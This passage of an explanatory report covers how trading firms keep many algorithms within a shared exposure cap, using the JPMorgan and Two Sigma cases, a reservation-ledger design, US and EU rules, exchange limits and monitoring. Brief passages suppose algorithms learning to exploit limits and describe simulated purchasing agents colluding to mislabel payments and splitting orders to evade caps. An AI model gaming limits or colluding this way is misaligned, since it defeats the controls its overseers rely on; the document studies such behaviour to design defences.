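The CIO's staff had argued that the old model overstated risk, so the change wasn't necessarily a deliberate attempt to evade the limit. But they wanted a lower figure, and an error in the new model helped to produce one. JPMorgan's internal task force reported in 2013 that a spreadsheet had divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This halved the estimated size of every move. For example, a rise from 4% to 6% is a change of 2 percentage points, which is 40% of the average (5) but only 20% of the sum (10).

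This resembles the selection problem with risk estimates described earlier, except that the choice was between models rather than portfolios. Traders have more reason to look for an error that raises VaR and creates a breach than for one that lowers VaR and helps them stay within the limit. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, which raised the CIO's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

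There were warnings besides VaR. The CIO exceeded its risk limits and warning thresholds more than 330 times between January and April. It exceeded one limit on the portfolio's sensitivity to credit prices by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Around the start of March, a separate measure estimated the worst loss over a year at $6.3 billion, close to the $6.2 billion that the bank eventually lost. CIO staff dismissed that estimate as unrealistic.

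The bank detected the breaches promptly but didn't make the traders reduce their positions. Managers treated many limits as prompts for discussion and sometimes raised them. On March 23, the head of the CIO ordered the traders to stop trading. News reports about the positions appeared in early April, and the bank announced large losses in May.

Optimisation explains only part of the case. The subcommittee also found that the traders had hidden losses by valuing their positions too favourably, which is closer to rogue trading. The people involved also made the decisions themselves rather than supervising an algorithm. But an algorithm designed to cut risk-weighted assets as cheaply as possible could have chosen the same kind of trade, since adding an apparent hedge costs less at first than closing a losing position.

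### Two Sigma's duplicated forecasts

The Two Sigma case concerns differences between the computer models that the New York investment firm uses to forecast prices and decide what to trade. If several models make the same forecast for the same reasons, a firm that treats them as independent will take a larger position than it intends. For example, if the firm gives ten models equal weight and one copies another without the firm's knowledge, the copied forecast counts for 20% of the decision instead of 10%.

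Two Sigma settled with the SEC in January 2025. It agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties and had already repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts, according to Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities* (2025). According to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*, the regulator said staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of model parameters, the settings that control how a model behaves. Two Sigma took four years to deal with the problem.

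The accusations against the researcher, Jian Wu, are separate and remain unproved. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Wu allegedly told the firm the forecasts were unique. The SEC says the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it hadn't intended, and cost some clients at least $165 million.

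Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu changed the models after the firm had approved them and tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform. It alleges that Wu received about $23 million in inflated pay as a result and, when the firm discovered the scheme, made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

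Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a 2023 court filing quoted by Mint, Wu blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and its investment decisions, and said researchers commonly changed their models without approval. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive in September 2025. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the charges.

If the allegations are true, the local objective was Wu's pay, which depended on how valuable the models appeared to be. The firm's approval process should have been the safeguard. City News Service, a Shanghai news site, reports that Two Sigma required new models to be uncorrelated with existing ones, but a check at approval can't ensure this if someone can change the parameters afterwards. In Kurady and colleagues' insurance example, the customer likewise passes a check that nobody repeats when the facts change.

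Duplication matters because higher correlation between strategies can more than double a firm's total risk even if no individual strategy becomes riskier, as in the earlier example of ten strategies. But the public accounts don't give the correlations between Two Sigma's models or describe a specific exposure limit that the firm exceeded, so the case is better evidence of hidden duplication than of a breached dollar cap.

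The alleged changes continued for about 21 months. City News Service reports that managers noticed unusually high correlations among several models in the summer of 2023 and began an investigation. It also says that Wu's social media post about becoming rich had attracted attention to Wu's work, so monitoring may not have been the only reason for the discovery. Checking correlations between models was still useful, because each model's own results could look normal while it copied another.

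### Which breaches involved optimisation?

One way to tell optimisation from error is to check whether the breach improved the result that a person or algorithm was pursuing. Knight's breach did not, because the router's task was to fill customer orders and the extra trades came after those orders were full. At Citigroup, receiving $189 billion of orders instead of $58 million did not help the execution algorithm meet its objective. Both firms' systems had local objectives that ignored total exposure, which let the errors grow, but neither system exceeded a limit as a way of meeting its objective.

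At JPMorgan, adding offsetting positions and changing the VaR model both helped the CIO meet targets for measured risk. This is the clearest documented example of optimisation among the four cases, although people did the optimising and some of them also hid losses. In the Wu case, the trades came from algorithms, but the alleged optimiser was again a person. According to the charges, copying successful forecasts increased Wu's pay.

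The errors came to light within minutes, while the other two problems lasted for weeks or months. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because managers have less reason to investigate results they hope to see. Optimisation produces such results, for example a lower VaR or a profitable new model, whereas an error usually produces something nobody wants, such as a large unexplained position.

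The lack of a case involving a learning algorithm is only weak evidence that such algorithms don't exploit limits. Regulators usually investigate after a large loss, a market disruption or a complaint. If an algorithm had learned to hold positions whose VaR understated their risk, regulators might have no reason to investigate until a rare, large loss occurred. Even then, investigators would need records of the algorithm's training and its rejected orders to distinguish learned behaviour from a bad forecast or a software bug.

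The error cases are still relevant to learning algorithms because the same limits would apply to them. If Knight had connected a learning algorithm to its router, the $2 million limit on the 33 Account wouldn't have stopped its orders either. At Citigroup, an algorithm that had learned nothing about the limits could have submitted a basket with $1.9 billion in each of 349 stocks without exceeding the $2 billion limit on any of them.

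## How can limits be designed so that obeying each one protects the total?

A firm can keep its total exposure within a limit either by giving each algorithm a fixed share of that limit or by checking every order against a shared running total before sending it. Fixed shares are simple and fast but leave capacity unused. A shared total leaves less unused, but every order has to pass through a common record. The evidence comes from arithmetic, regulators' rules, an exchange's specification and one simulation of purchasing agents, not from a test of these designs at a trading firm.

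### Fixed shares

The firm in the running example could rule out a breach by cutting each algorithm's limit from $10 million to $5 million. Each algorithm could then check its own orders without waiting for the others.

The test has to include open orders. Otherwise an algorithm that holds $4 million could send two orders for $1 million each, pass both times because neither order has traded yet, and end up with $6 million.

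The drawback is unused capacity. If only two algorithms trade, they can hold $10 million between them, and the other $40 million is unavailable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accepts both the method and this drawback in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). In its example, a broker allows a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges by setting a limit of $200,000 at each. Even if the customer has unused credit at one exchange, the broker can't raise the limit at another.

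A firm can still move capacity between algorithms if it lowers one limit before raising the other. To transfer $3 million from algorithm B to algorithm A, it lowers B's limit from $5 million to $2 million, confirms that B's position and open orders fit within the new limit, and only then raises A's limit from $5 million to $8 million. If it raised A's limit first, the two could briefly hold $13 million.

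### A shared ledger with reservations

The alternative is a ledger, a single record of positions and open orders with running totals for each algorithm, each desk and the firm. The ledger reserves capacity for an order when the algorithm submits it, and releases whatever doesn't trade. A simple version for net exposure works like this:

```
Each account (every algorithm, every desk, the firm) holds:
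    position    dollars held: positive if long, negative if short
    open_buys   dollars reserved for buy orders
    open_sells  dollars reserved for sell orders
    cap         limit on net exposure

SUBMIT(order)
    amount = quantity × highest price at which the order could trade
    lock the algorithm, desk and firm accounts together
        for each account:
            buy:  if position + open_buys + amount > cap:
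                      reject, unlock and stop
            sell: if position - open_sells - amount < -cap:
                      reject, unlock and stop
        for each account: add amount to open_buys or open_sells
        save the order as LIVE
    unlock, then send the order to the exchange

FILL(order, fill_id, quantity, price)
    if the ledger already contains fill_id, ignore the message
    lock the three accounts
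        release the reservation for the quantity that traded
        add quantity × price to position (subtract it for a sale)
    unlock

CANCEL(order)
    ask the exchange to cancel, but keep the reservation
    when the exchange confirms, release the untraded amount

DISCONNECT(session)
    reject new orders from the session
    mark its live orders UNKNOWN and keep their reservations
    get each order's final state from the exchange by another route
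    record missed fills, release cancelled amounts, reopen the session

EXCEPTION(order, approver, expiry)
    confirm that the risk function has approved this order
    reserve it in a separate exception account with its own cap
    at expiry, cancel whatever has not traded
```

The lock makes the three checks and three reservations a single indivisible step, so the ledger would reject the second of the two $3 million orders in the earlier race.

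Buys and sells need separate reservations because one side can trade without the other. If the firm has $30 million of open buy orders and $30 million of open sell orders, a falling market might fill only the buys. When the firm cancels an order, its reservation also stays in place until the exchange confirms the cancellation, because the order can still trade while the request is on its way.

Lost connections are harder to handle. Many exchanges offer a service that cancels a firm's resting orders when its connection drops. The FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, describes this as a best-effort service and recommends making it optional, because cancelling orders can add risk. For example, one of them might have been about to close a large position. Even with the service on, the firm doesn't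 know which orders traded before the exchange cancelled the rest, so the ledger keeps every reservation until the firm finds out.

The FIA recommends counting both positions and open orders, but calls a limit on intraday positions a "speed bump" because firms struggle to collect accurate opening positions when they trade through several channels. If the opening position is wrong, the system will enforce the wrong limit all day.

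With a shared ledger, the local limits no longer have to add up to the cap. The table shows how much the firm would hold under each design, assuming every order is a purchase.

| Design | Two algorithms want $25 million each | All ten want $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits of $10 million | $20 million | $100 million (breach) |
| Fixed shares of $5 million | $10 million | $50 million |
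| Ledger with local limits of $10 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Ledger with local limits of $25 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The last design uses the most capacity, but the two fastest algorithms could take all of it. Smaller local limits still help divide capacity among the algorithms and contain one that malfunctions.

Rising prices can push a firm over its limit without any new order, and reservations don't prevent this. After such a breach, the ledger will reject purchases and accept sales, as long as the firm keeps revaluing its positions at current prices. A firm could stop new purchases at $45 million to leave room for prices to rise by 11%.

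### A test with fifty purchasing agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* tests a ledger of this kind in a simulation of procurement rather than trading. Fifty agents each buy supplies for one product line, in orders of up to $50,000. The company accepts up to $250,000 of exposure, which is the money it couldn't recover if it had to undo the purchases. On average, it can recover about three-quarters of an order's value. For 50 of the simulation's 1,000 time steps, a price alert makes every agent 100 times as likely to place an order.

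With only a cap on each order and a rate limit for each agent, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Ten agents were safe under the same rules, but 200 reached 9.7 times the tolerance and 1,000 reached 48 times. Each added agent increased the total spending the rules allowed, while the company's tolerance stayed the same.

The ledger stayed well within the tolerance in all 300 runs because it reserves 52% of each order's value, which the actual loss exceeds only about 5% of the time. The average loss is 25%, so when the ledger is full, real exposure is about 48% of the tolerance. A company that used the ledger would leave roughly half its tolerance unused in exchange for that safety.

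A circuit breaker, which halts all buying once recorded losses reach the tolerance, did worse. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance with instant data and 2.2 times with a delay of 50 steps, the length of the whole burst of orders. Knight's staff had a similar problem when they relied on a monitor that showed positions after the trades.

The researchers also tried to get past the limits by splitting a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. Local checks let all of it through. The ledger let through $459,000, no matter how finely they split the transfer. Adding a cap of 5% of the budget per agent reduced that to $200,000, even with 40 agents working together.

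The paper lists fixed shares among the alternatives it ran but gives no result for them. Judging by the paper's figures, they would probably have worked badly. An equal share of the $250,000 is $5,000 per agent, but a typical $15,000 order needs a reservation of $7,800, so most orders would fail even on a quiet day. Fixed shares would hinder trading algorithms less, since they can usually split an order to fit what remains of their share.

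### What the ledger blocked

The ledger accepted every routine order before the price alert but only 14% of the orders during the burst. The budget was then used up, so the ledger also blocked routine orders until the budget reset. Letting a human approve up to 50 more orders restored later activity to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure, which the ledger recorded separately. Doubling the budget allowed the ledger to accept more orders during the burst, but the company then exceeded its tolerance in up to a third of runs.

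Limits in the middle of the hierarchy also helped. When one group of agents misbehaved and used up the common budget, a well-behaved group completed only 48% of its orders. A sub-budget of 60% of the total raised that to 89%. Desk limits at a trading firm could similarly stop one desk from using all the capacity that the others need.

### When the reservation is too small

A ledger limits only the amounts entered in it. When the researchers halved the reservations, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs with no warning. Quadrupling them was safe, but only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead. When colluding agents labeled final payments as refundable, the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs.

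Correlated losses caused a similar failure. In one test, the alert that triggered the orders also cut the recoverable share of the company's spending from 75% to 25%. Real exposure then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the ledger's total never went over budget. Raising the reservations during the burst worked well only if it happened almost immediately. A delay of five steps still left breaches in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten was no better than doing nothing.

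If a trading firm reserves capacity in units of estimated risk, and the estimate comes from calm markets, its ledger can add up correctly and still allow too much risk when correlations rise. A ledger in dollars avoids that error, because a $3 million purchase uses $3 million of the cap whatever the correlation. But it also rejects more harmless orders. In the simulation, reservations that reflected each order's real risk allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on face value. So a firm has some reason to use both, with the dollar cap set high enough that it blocks orders only when the risk estimate has failed.

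### What the rules require before an order goes out

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate" for each customer and for the broker itself. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), "credit" generally refers to customers' trading and "capital" to the broker's own. The rule covers market makers' quotes as well as ordinary orders.

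When the SEC wrote the rule, one commenter wanted brokers to count only executed orders. The SEC decided that brokers should count orders on entry, because exposure can build up quickly. It lets them discount an open order by the chance that it won't trade, as long as they keep checking the model they use to calculate the discount.

That discount can leave too little in reserve. Suppose 5% of a market maker's open buy orders usually trade, so the ledger reserves $5 million for $100 million of orders. If the market drops sharply, sellers may fill most of those orders within seconds, and the firm's exposure could approach $100 million. The discount is therefore least reliable when falling prices are already causing losses on the new position.

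Brokers can either set granular limits that together make a reasonable threshold or aggregate exposure across accounts and systems before each trade, according to *Market Access Controls* from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. SEC staff add that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them. In June 2026 the SEC proposed further amendments to the market access rule. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes them as conforming changes that accompany the repeal of other trading rules.

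The European standard RTS 6 is more specific about individual orders. Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires automatic limits on an order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must count every order toward these limits as soon as they send it to a trading venue. They must also count how often a strategy repeats itself and disable the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated person turns it back on. A repetition limit like this might have stopped Knight's router, which kept sending orders for instructions it had already filled.

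None of those controls caps total exposure. Another paragraph comes closer by requiring firms to block or cancel orders that risk breaching the firm's own risk thresholds. It calls for controls on clients, instruments, traders, desks or the whole firm "where appropriate", but it doesn't specify how to combine them, so a firm that follows the rules on individual orders may still need to design its own way to limit the total.

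The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) goes further in a February 2026 briefing, available from the Dutch regulator AFM. It expects firms to limit parent orders as well as child orders, and to check the child orders' cumulative total against the parent. It also says traders must not be able to get around a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. When setting limits, firms should consider all the signals their algorithms might act on, including those from reinforcement learning and generative AI.

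Each of these designs also needs rules for exceptions. Under RTS 6, an exception applies to one specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends a process for returning temporary limits to their original values. *The Irreversibility Budget* keeps approved exceptions in a separate account, as in the pseudocode, so that an approval is never counted as spare capacity for other orders.

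### Limits at the exchange

An exchange can add a check that works even if the firm's own software has failed. Cboe (2026), which runs several US stock exchanges, offers four limits for each trading firm or group of strategies. Two count only completed trades, and the other two also count open orders. Each pair has one gross limit and one net limit.

These measures differ from a firm's own exposure figures. Cboe's gross limit adds purchases and sales, so a firm that buys $10 million of shares and then sells them has used $20 million of the limit while holding nothing. One of the net limits subtracts sells from buys and includes open orders. A firm with open orders to buy $30 million of shares and sell $30 million would show a total of zero under that limit. The total would still be zero if only the buy orders traded, although the firm would have bought $30 million of shares. The net limit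 on completed trades would count that purchase, so a firm has good reason to set both net limits.

Cboe applies the limits after trades happen. A program adds up completed trades from all the exchange's matching units, the computers that pair buyers with sellers. If the total breaches a limit, the program sends the units a message to reject new orders and, if the firm has chosen this option, to cancel resting ones. Cboe says the message normally arrives in less than a millisecond, but warns that trading can still go past the limit. For example, a single order that matches several resting orders runs to completion even if it crosses the limit partway through.

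A millisecond would hardly matter in a fault like Knight's, because Knight's gross exposure grew by only about $2,500 per millisecond across all exchanges. A single $20 million order could exceed the limit by far more, so an exchange limit works best alongside a cap on order size. An exchange limit also covers only the trades made at that exchange, so a firm with a $50 million limit at each of five exchanges is allowed $250 million in total. ESMA tells firms not to rely solely on trading venues' controls.

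### Gross, net, stress and concentration limits together

If a firm limits only one measure of exposure, an algorithm can still build large positions that the measure counts as small. Suppose the firm adds three limits to its net cap: $120 million gross, $15 million in any one company, and a *stress* limit of $15 million on the loss if all shares fall by 20%. The table shows four portfolios, in millions of dollars, with breaches in bold.

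| Portfolio | Net | Gross | Largest company | Stress loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 50 | 120 | 15 | 15 |
| Long $6 million in each of ten companies | **60** | 60 | 6 | 12 |
| Long seven companies and short seven others, $10 million each | 0 | **140** | 10 | 0 |
| Long $40 million in one company, short $5 million in each of eight others | 0 | 80 | **40** | 0 |
| Sold put options on a share index | 20 | 20 | Under 2 | **20** |

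Each portfolio breaches only one of the four limits. The options cover $200 million of shares but pay out only after a 10% fall, so for small moves they behave like $20 million of shares. The firm would have to pay about $20 million if the shares fell 20%.

Stress losses suit a ledger because the firm's loss in any one scenario is the sum of the losses on its positions. The ledger can therefore keep a running total for each scenario and reserve against it. VaR doesn't add up this way, so the firm would have to recalculate it for the whole portfolio. However, a stress limit covers only the scenarios the firm has chosen. An algorithm could still build a position that loses money in a scenario the firm left out, such as a fall in one group of shares while another rises. Gross and concentration limits provide some protection in such cases.

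### Charging algorithms for the risk they add

A limit leaves an algorithm's objective unchanged until an order fails. A firm could instead charge each algorithm for its contribution to the total risk, so that the algorithm takes account of it with every trade. If pᵢ is one strategy's profit, P is the firm's total profit and σ(P) is the volatility of that total, the contribution is

cᵢ = Cov(pᵢ, P) / σ(P)

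where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two move together. The contributions add up exactly to the firm's volatility.

A hypothetical firm runs three strategies, A, B and C, each with a volatility of $1 million. A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with C. The firm's volatility is $1.48 million. A and B contribute about $809,000 each, and C contributes about −$135,000. If the firm charges two cents a day per dollar of contribution, A and B each pay about $16,200 a day, and C receives about $2,700 for reducing the firm's risk. Under separate limits, C would get no reward for its hedge.

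Some theory supports changing incentives in this way. *Optimal Decentralized Investment Management* (van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen, 2008) models a chief investment officer who divides money among managers, each responsible for one asset class. The officer loses diversification, can't observe how much risk each manager is willing to take, and may have a different time horizon from the managers. The paper shows that these problems can leave the officer much worse off. Its remedy is a carefully designed performance benchmark, which, like a risk charge, changes what each manager tries to maximise.

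A charge can't replace the cap, because an algorithm will pay it whenever a forecast is profitable enough. The charge also depends on estimated correlations, and an optimiser can exploit errors in those just as it can with VaR. The right charge changes with what the other algorithms hold. If A and B close their positions, C is no longer a hedge and contributes its whole $1 million to the total. If the firm offers all ten algorithms the same credit for short positions at once, they may all go short and leave the firm with too large a short position.

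### How fast a shared check can be

A central ledger delays every order. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, reserving and confirming one order across three levels took 2.6 microseconds on one computer. With 32 processes competing for the same total, the ledger handled a few hundred thousand orders per second. Knight's faulty router produced about 1,500 trades per second, so order volume shouldn't be a problem for most firms. But the test kept everything in memory, and a real ledger would take longer because it also has to save each reservation so that it survives a crash.

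Distance is a bigger obstacle because a signal needs more than 50 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back through optical fibre, far too long for a market maker updating its prices. The firm could give each office a block of capacity in advance, for example $20 million, and keep $10 million in reserve. Each office checks orders against its own block and contacts the reserve only when it needs more. The blocks and the reserve always add up to $50 million, so both offices can continue safely if the link fails. One office may still reject an order while the other has room, but much less often than with ten fixed shares.

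### Hedges and exits that a limit blocks

Checks always block some useful trades. Those in *TradeGauntlet* reduced one model's two-sided fills by about 15%. A more serious problem arises when a check blocks a trade meant to reduce risk. Suppose the firm is long $48 million, and an arbitrage algorithm wants to buy $5 million of one stock and short $5 million of another. The pair adds nothing to net exposure, but the ledger will reject the purchase and accept the sale, leaving the algorithm with an unhedged short position. The firm can avoid this by linking the two orders and releasing the purchase only as the sale fills, though the price of the first stock may rise in the meantime.

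Exchange limits can have a similar effect. After a breach, Cboe rejects all new orders in the affected group, so a firm that has bought too much can't sell there until somebody raises the limit above its current exposure. The FIA notes that some kill switches (functions that stop trading) let risk-reducing orders through. That is safer for a firm with a bad position, but only if its position records are accurate enough to show which orders reduce risk.

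A shared net limit can even prevent an algorithm from closing its own position. In the earlier example of seven long and three short positions of $10 million each, the firm reaches its $50 million cap when one of the short algorithms buys back its shares. When another tries to do the same, the ledger rejects the order because it would take the firm to $60 million, so that algorithm has to stay short even if it is losing money.

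The firm can prevent this by capping the algorithms' combined long positions at $50 million and their combined short positions at $50 million, tracking each total separately. Net exposure then can't exceed $50 million on either side. Closing a position only lowers one of the totals, so neither cap can block it. The firm gives up some capacity, because under these caps it couldn't have built the $70 million of long positions in the example. If enough algorithms want to take opposing positions, it can still hold $50 million on each side, five times the $10 million that two algorithms could hold with fixed shares on a quiet day.

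## What monitoring and records reveal a breach?

A firm can detect a breach of its total limit by counting its positions independently of its algorithms. Records then help it find the cause, which might be bad data, a shared signal or an algorithm that has learned to exploit a limit. A firm needs both the count and the records even if it checks every order against a shared ledger, because prices move, the ledger's opening position can be wrong, and orders can reach the market by a route the ledger doesn't cover. The evidence comes from European and US rules, simulations and illustrative arithmetic, not from measurements of how well trading firms' monitoring works.

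### Counting positions twice

Many exchanges send each firm a second copy of its trades, called a drop copy, over a separate connection. A risk system can use it to build a position count that doesn't depend on the algorithms' reports:

1. Start with the overnight position confirmed by the clearing broker, which settles the firm's trades.
2. Add or subtract every trade in the exchanges' copies, using each trade's identification number to avoid counting it twice.
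3. Value the positions at current prices, and convert futures, options and funds to a common unit.
4. Compare the result with the algorithm's own count and with the ledger.

Suppose an algorithm reports holding 120,000 shares at $50, or $6 million, but the exchange's copy shows 150,000 shares, or $7.5 million. The algorithm calculates that it can buy another $4 million under its $10 million limit. If it does, it will hold $11.5 million, even though its own check passed.

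If two counts of a position differ but match again within a second, the cause is probably a delayed message. If the gap lasts, the firm can check purchases against the higher count and sales against the lower one until it finds the cause. Waiting to act is risky, since the trading agent in *TradeTrap* took very large positions when it had a false view of its holdings.

Two counts can also agree and both be wrong. If both systems look up the value of a futures contract in the same table, and the table lists $5 per index point instead of $50, both will understate the position's value tenfold. The clearing broker's figures could reveal the error because the broker has its own table. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with the open orders and exposures that exchanges, brokers, clearing members and data providers report. Firms must do this in real time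 if the other party reports in real time.

### Ten ordinary reports

Suppose a firm limits each of its ten algorithms to $10 million and allows no more than $25 million in any one industry. Each algorithm sends its desk a report, and a warning appears when the algorithm uses more than 80% of its own limit.

| Algorithm | Net position | Share of own limit | Of which technology shares |
|---|---|---|---|
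| 1 | $6.5 million | 65% | $4 million |
| 2 | $5.5 million | 55% | $3 million |
| 3 | $7.0 million | 70% | $5 million |
| 4 | $4.5 million | 45% | $2 million |
| 5 | $6.0 million | 60% | $4 million |
| 6 | $7.5 million | 75% | $5 million |
| 7 | $5.0 million | 50% | $3 million |
| 8 | $6.5 million | 65% | $4 million |
| 9 | $5.5 million | 55% | $3 million |
| 10 | $4.0 million | 40% | $2 million |
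| **Firm** | **$58 million** | **116% of the $50 million cap** | **$35 million** |

No algorithm triggers a warning, but the firm has breached both its net cap and its industry limit. A 10% fall in the market would cost it $5.8 million, more than the $5 million its directors agreed to risk.

Risk estimates could also hide a breach of the firm's limit if the algorithms' returns become more correlated than the firm assumed. Say ten algorithms each have a daily volatility of $120,000, within their individual limits of $200,000, and the firm's limit is $600,000. At the correlation of 0.1 that the firm assumed when it set the limits, total volatility would be about $523,000. At 0.7, it would be about $1.03 million, which exceeds the firm's limit even though each algorithm is within its own.

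A firm may not notice that its algorithms have become more correlated if it looks only at their past profits. If they all bought technology shares this morning, last month's profits don't reflect those holdings. Applying last month's price changes to today's holdings gives a more current estimate of the correlation, though it still misses any change since then in how the shares move together.

### Choosing what triggers an alert

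An alert on limit use should include open orders and take account of how fast exposure is growing. If exposure grows by g dollars per second and the firm needs T seconds to stop it, the alert has to come at

cap − g × T

If a firm's exposure limit is $50 million and a person needs 65 seconds to respond to a warning, the warning must come at $43.5 million when exposure grows by $100,000 a second. At $500,000 a second, it must come at $17.5 million, a level the firm may pass on many ordinary days, so a fast-growing position needs an automatic stop.

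That stop also needs current data, as the delayed circuit breaker in the purchasing simulation showed.

The firm can compare its latest estimates of correlation and common risk factors with the figures it used to set the limits. In the earlier example, the alert would come at a correlation of 0.17, when the ten strategies together reach the firm's volatility limit. The firm can also add up its exposure to each industry, index or interest rate across all instruments, which shows when futures, options and funds carry the same risk under separate limits.

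Repeated rejections show that an algorithm keeps submitting orders above its limit. The cause may be a bug, such as resending an order without checking the reply, or the algorithm may have learned to try different sizes until one is accepted. Orders that shrink after each rejection, for example from $3 million to $2 million to $1.5 million, fit learned behavior better than a bug, although ordinary software may also reduce an order to fit the remaining capacity.

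Positions that stay just below a limit are harder to interpret. If an algorithm's closing positions were spread evenly between zero and its limit, about 10 in every 100 would fall in the top tenth of that range. An algorithm that closes there on 60 days out of 100 deserves a review, but it may just have a profitable strategy and a small limit.

A second risk measure that the algorithm isn't optimizing against helps to separate the two. Suppose an algorithm uses 98% of its VaR limit all month, while its estimated loss in a 20% market fall rises from $1 million to $4 million. The firm would see this pattern if the algorithm were moving into positions whose risk VaR understates.

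### Missed problems and false alarms

Most alerts will be false if real problems are rare, even when the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose ten algorithms trade on 250 days a year, giving 2,500 algorithm-days, and 10 of those involve a real problem.

| Detector (illustrative) | Problems caught | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Chance an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 6 | 12 | 1 in 3 |
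| Sensitive | 90% | 5% | 9 | 125 | 1 in 15 |
| Very sensitive | 100% | 15% | 10 | 374 | 1 in 38 |

The rates in the last row come from a detector tested by Nandi and colleagues. It flagged all 2,400 simulated sessions in which an automated search had found ways around the conduct rules, but also 15% of a large market maker's legitimate sessions. The detector looks for manipulation rather than excess exposure, and the rates apply to one family of order patterns and one kind of trader, so they only show the size of trade-off a firm might face.

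If each review costs $100 and each missed problem costs $50,000, the very sensitive detector is the cheapest, at $38,400 a year. The sensitive one costs $63,400 and the strict one $201,800. But if the false alarms lead staff to dismiss half of the real alerts, the very sensitive detector's cost rises to $288,400. Such dismissals are a realistic concern, given the alerts that Citigroup's staff didn't escalate in 2022.

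If the positions and prices are right, an alert that the firm holds $58 million against a $50 million cap involves no guesswork, so the firm can block further purchases automatically. It can have people review alerts based on patterns, which do involve guesswork.

### Alerts and kill switches under RTS 6

RTS 6 applies in the EU, and the UK kept its own version after leaving. Three articles of RTS 6 deal directly with stopping a breach during trading.

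Article 16 requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time whenever they are sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must both do this, and the risk staff must be able to challenge the trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* sets the same five-second deadline for trading venues and requires them to monitor members' orders individually and in aggregate.

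At the average rate of Knight's faulty router, a firm would add $12.5 million of gross exposure in the five seconds allowed for an alert. That deadline doesn't cover the response, which has to follow "as soon as possible".

Article 16 is mainly about disorderly trading, so a firm could meet it without an alert on its total exposure. Article 17 applies more directly to ten algorithms sharing one cap. It requires firms to monitor their market and credit risk continuously, and to be able to calculate the exposure of the firm and of each trader and client in real time. For derivatives, firms must also control each strategy's maximum long, short and overall positions, in units that suit the instrument. When a control is triggered, the firm must take appropriate action, such as adjusting the algorithm, shutting it down or withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

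Article 12 requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at any or all venues. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

Cancelling orders doesn't close positions. If the firm in the example above stops all ten algorithms, it still holds $58 million of shares and has to sell $8 million to get back under its cap. It also needs another way to sell, because the algorithms that normally trade those shares are off.

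Stopping an algorithm can increase the firm's exposure. Suppose an algorithm has sold put options that behave like $20 million of shares and hedged them by shorting $20 million of shares. If the market falls and the options now behave like $30 million of shares, the algorithm would normally short about $10 million more. If the firm has stopped it, the extra exposure stays unhedged and grows as the market falls further, even though nobody has placed a new order.

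Article 14 therefore requires a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and a policy on when to use the kill switch. In the options example, the plan might block new option sales but leave the hedging program running, or name a trader to take over the hedge. The firm must also be able to shut the algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, so selling everything at once may not be acceptable either.

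### What the audit trail should contain

An audit trail should let an investigator work out what data the algorithm received, what actions it attempted and how the controls responded. RTS 6 sets a detailed format for the order records of high-frequency trading firms, which must record each order immediately after submission and keep the record for five years. The format covers the order itself well but omits much of what an investigator would need to explain a breach.

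| Record | Question it helps answer | Coverage in RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time, order time and sequence of events | Which order came first? | Standard fields |
| Codes for the deciding and executing algorithms | Which program was responsible? | Standard fields |
| Model version and parameters | Did behaviour change after an update? | Separate log of material software changes |
| Objective, including rewards and penalties | Did the breach improve the algorithm's score? | No specific field |
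| Inputs and when they arrived | Did it act on late or wrong data? | No specific field |
| Limit and running total at the check | Did the check use the right numbers? | No specific field |
| Orders blocked by the firm's own checks | Did it keep pushing against the limit? | Outside the order format, which starts at submission |
| Overrides | Who allowed the order, and for how long? | Approval rules, but no specific field |
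| Limit changes, with old and new values | Did someone raise the limit to fit the position? | No specific field |

Recording the running total matters most when algorithms share a limit. In the earlier race between two $3 million orders, the order records alone would show two ordinary purchases. Recording the total at each check would reveal the fault by showing that both algorithms had read $46 million.

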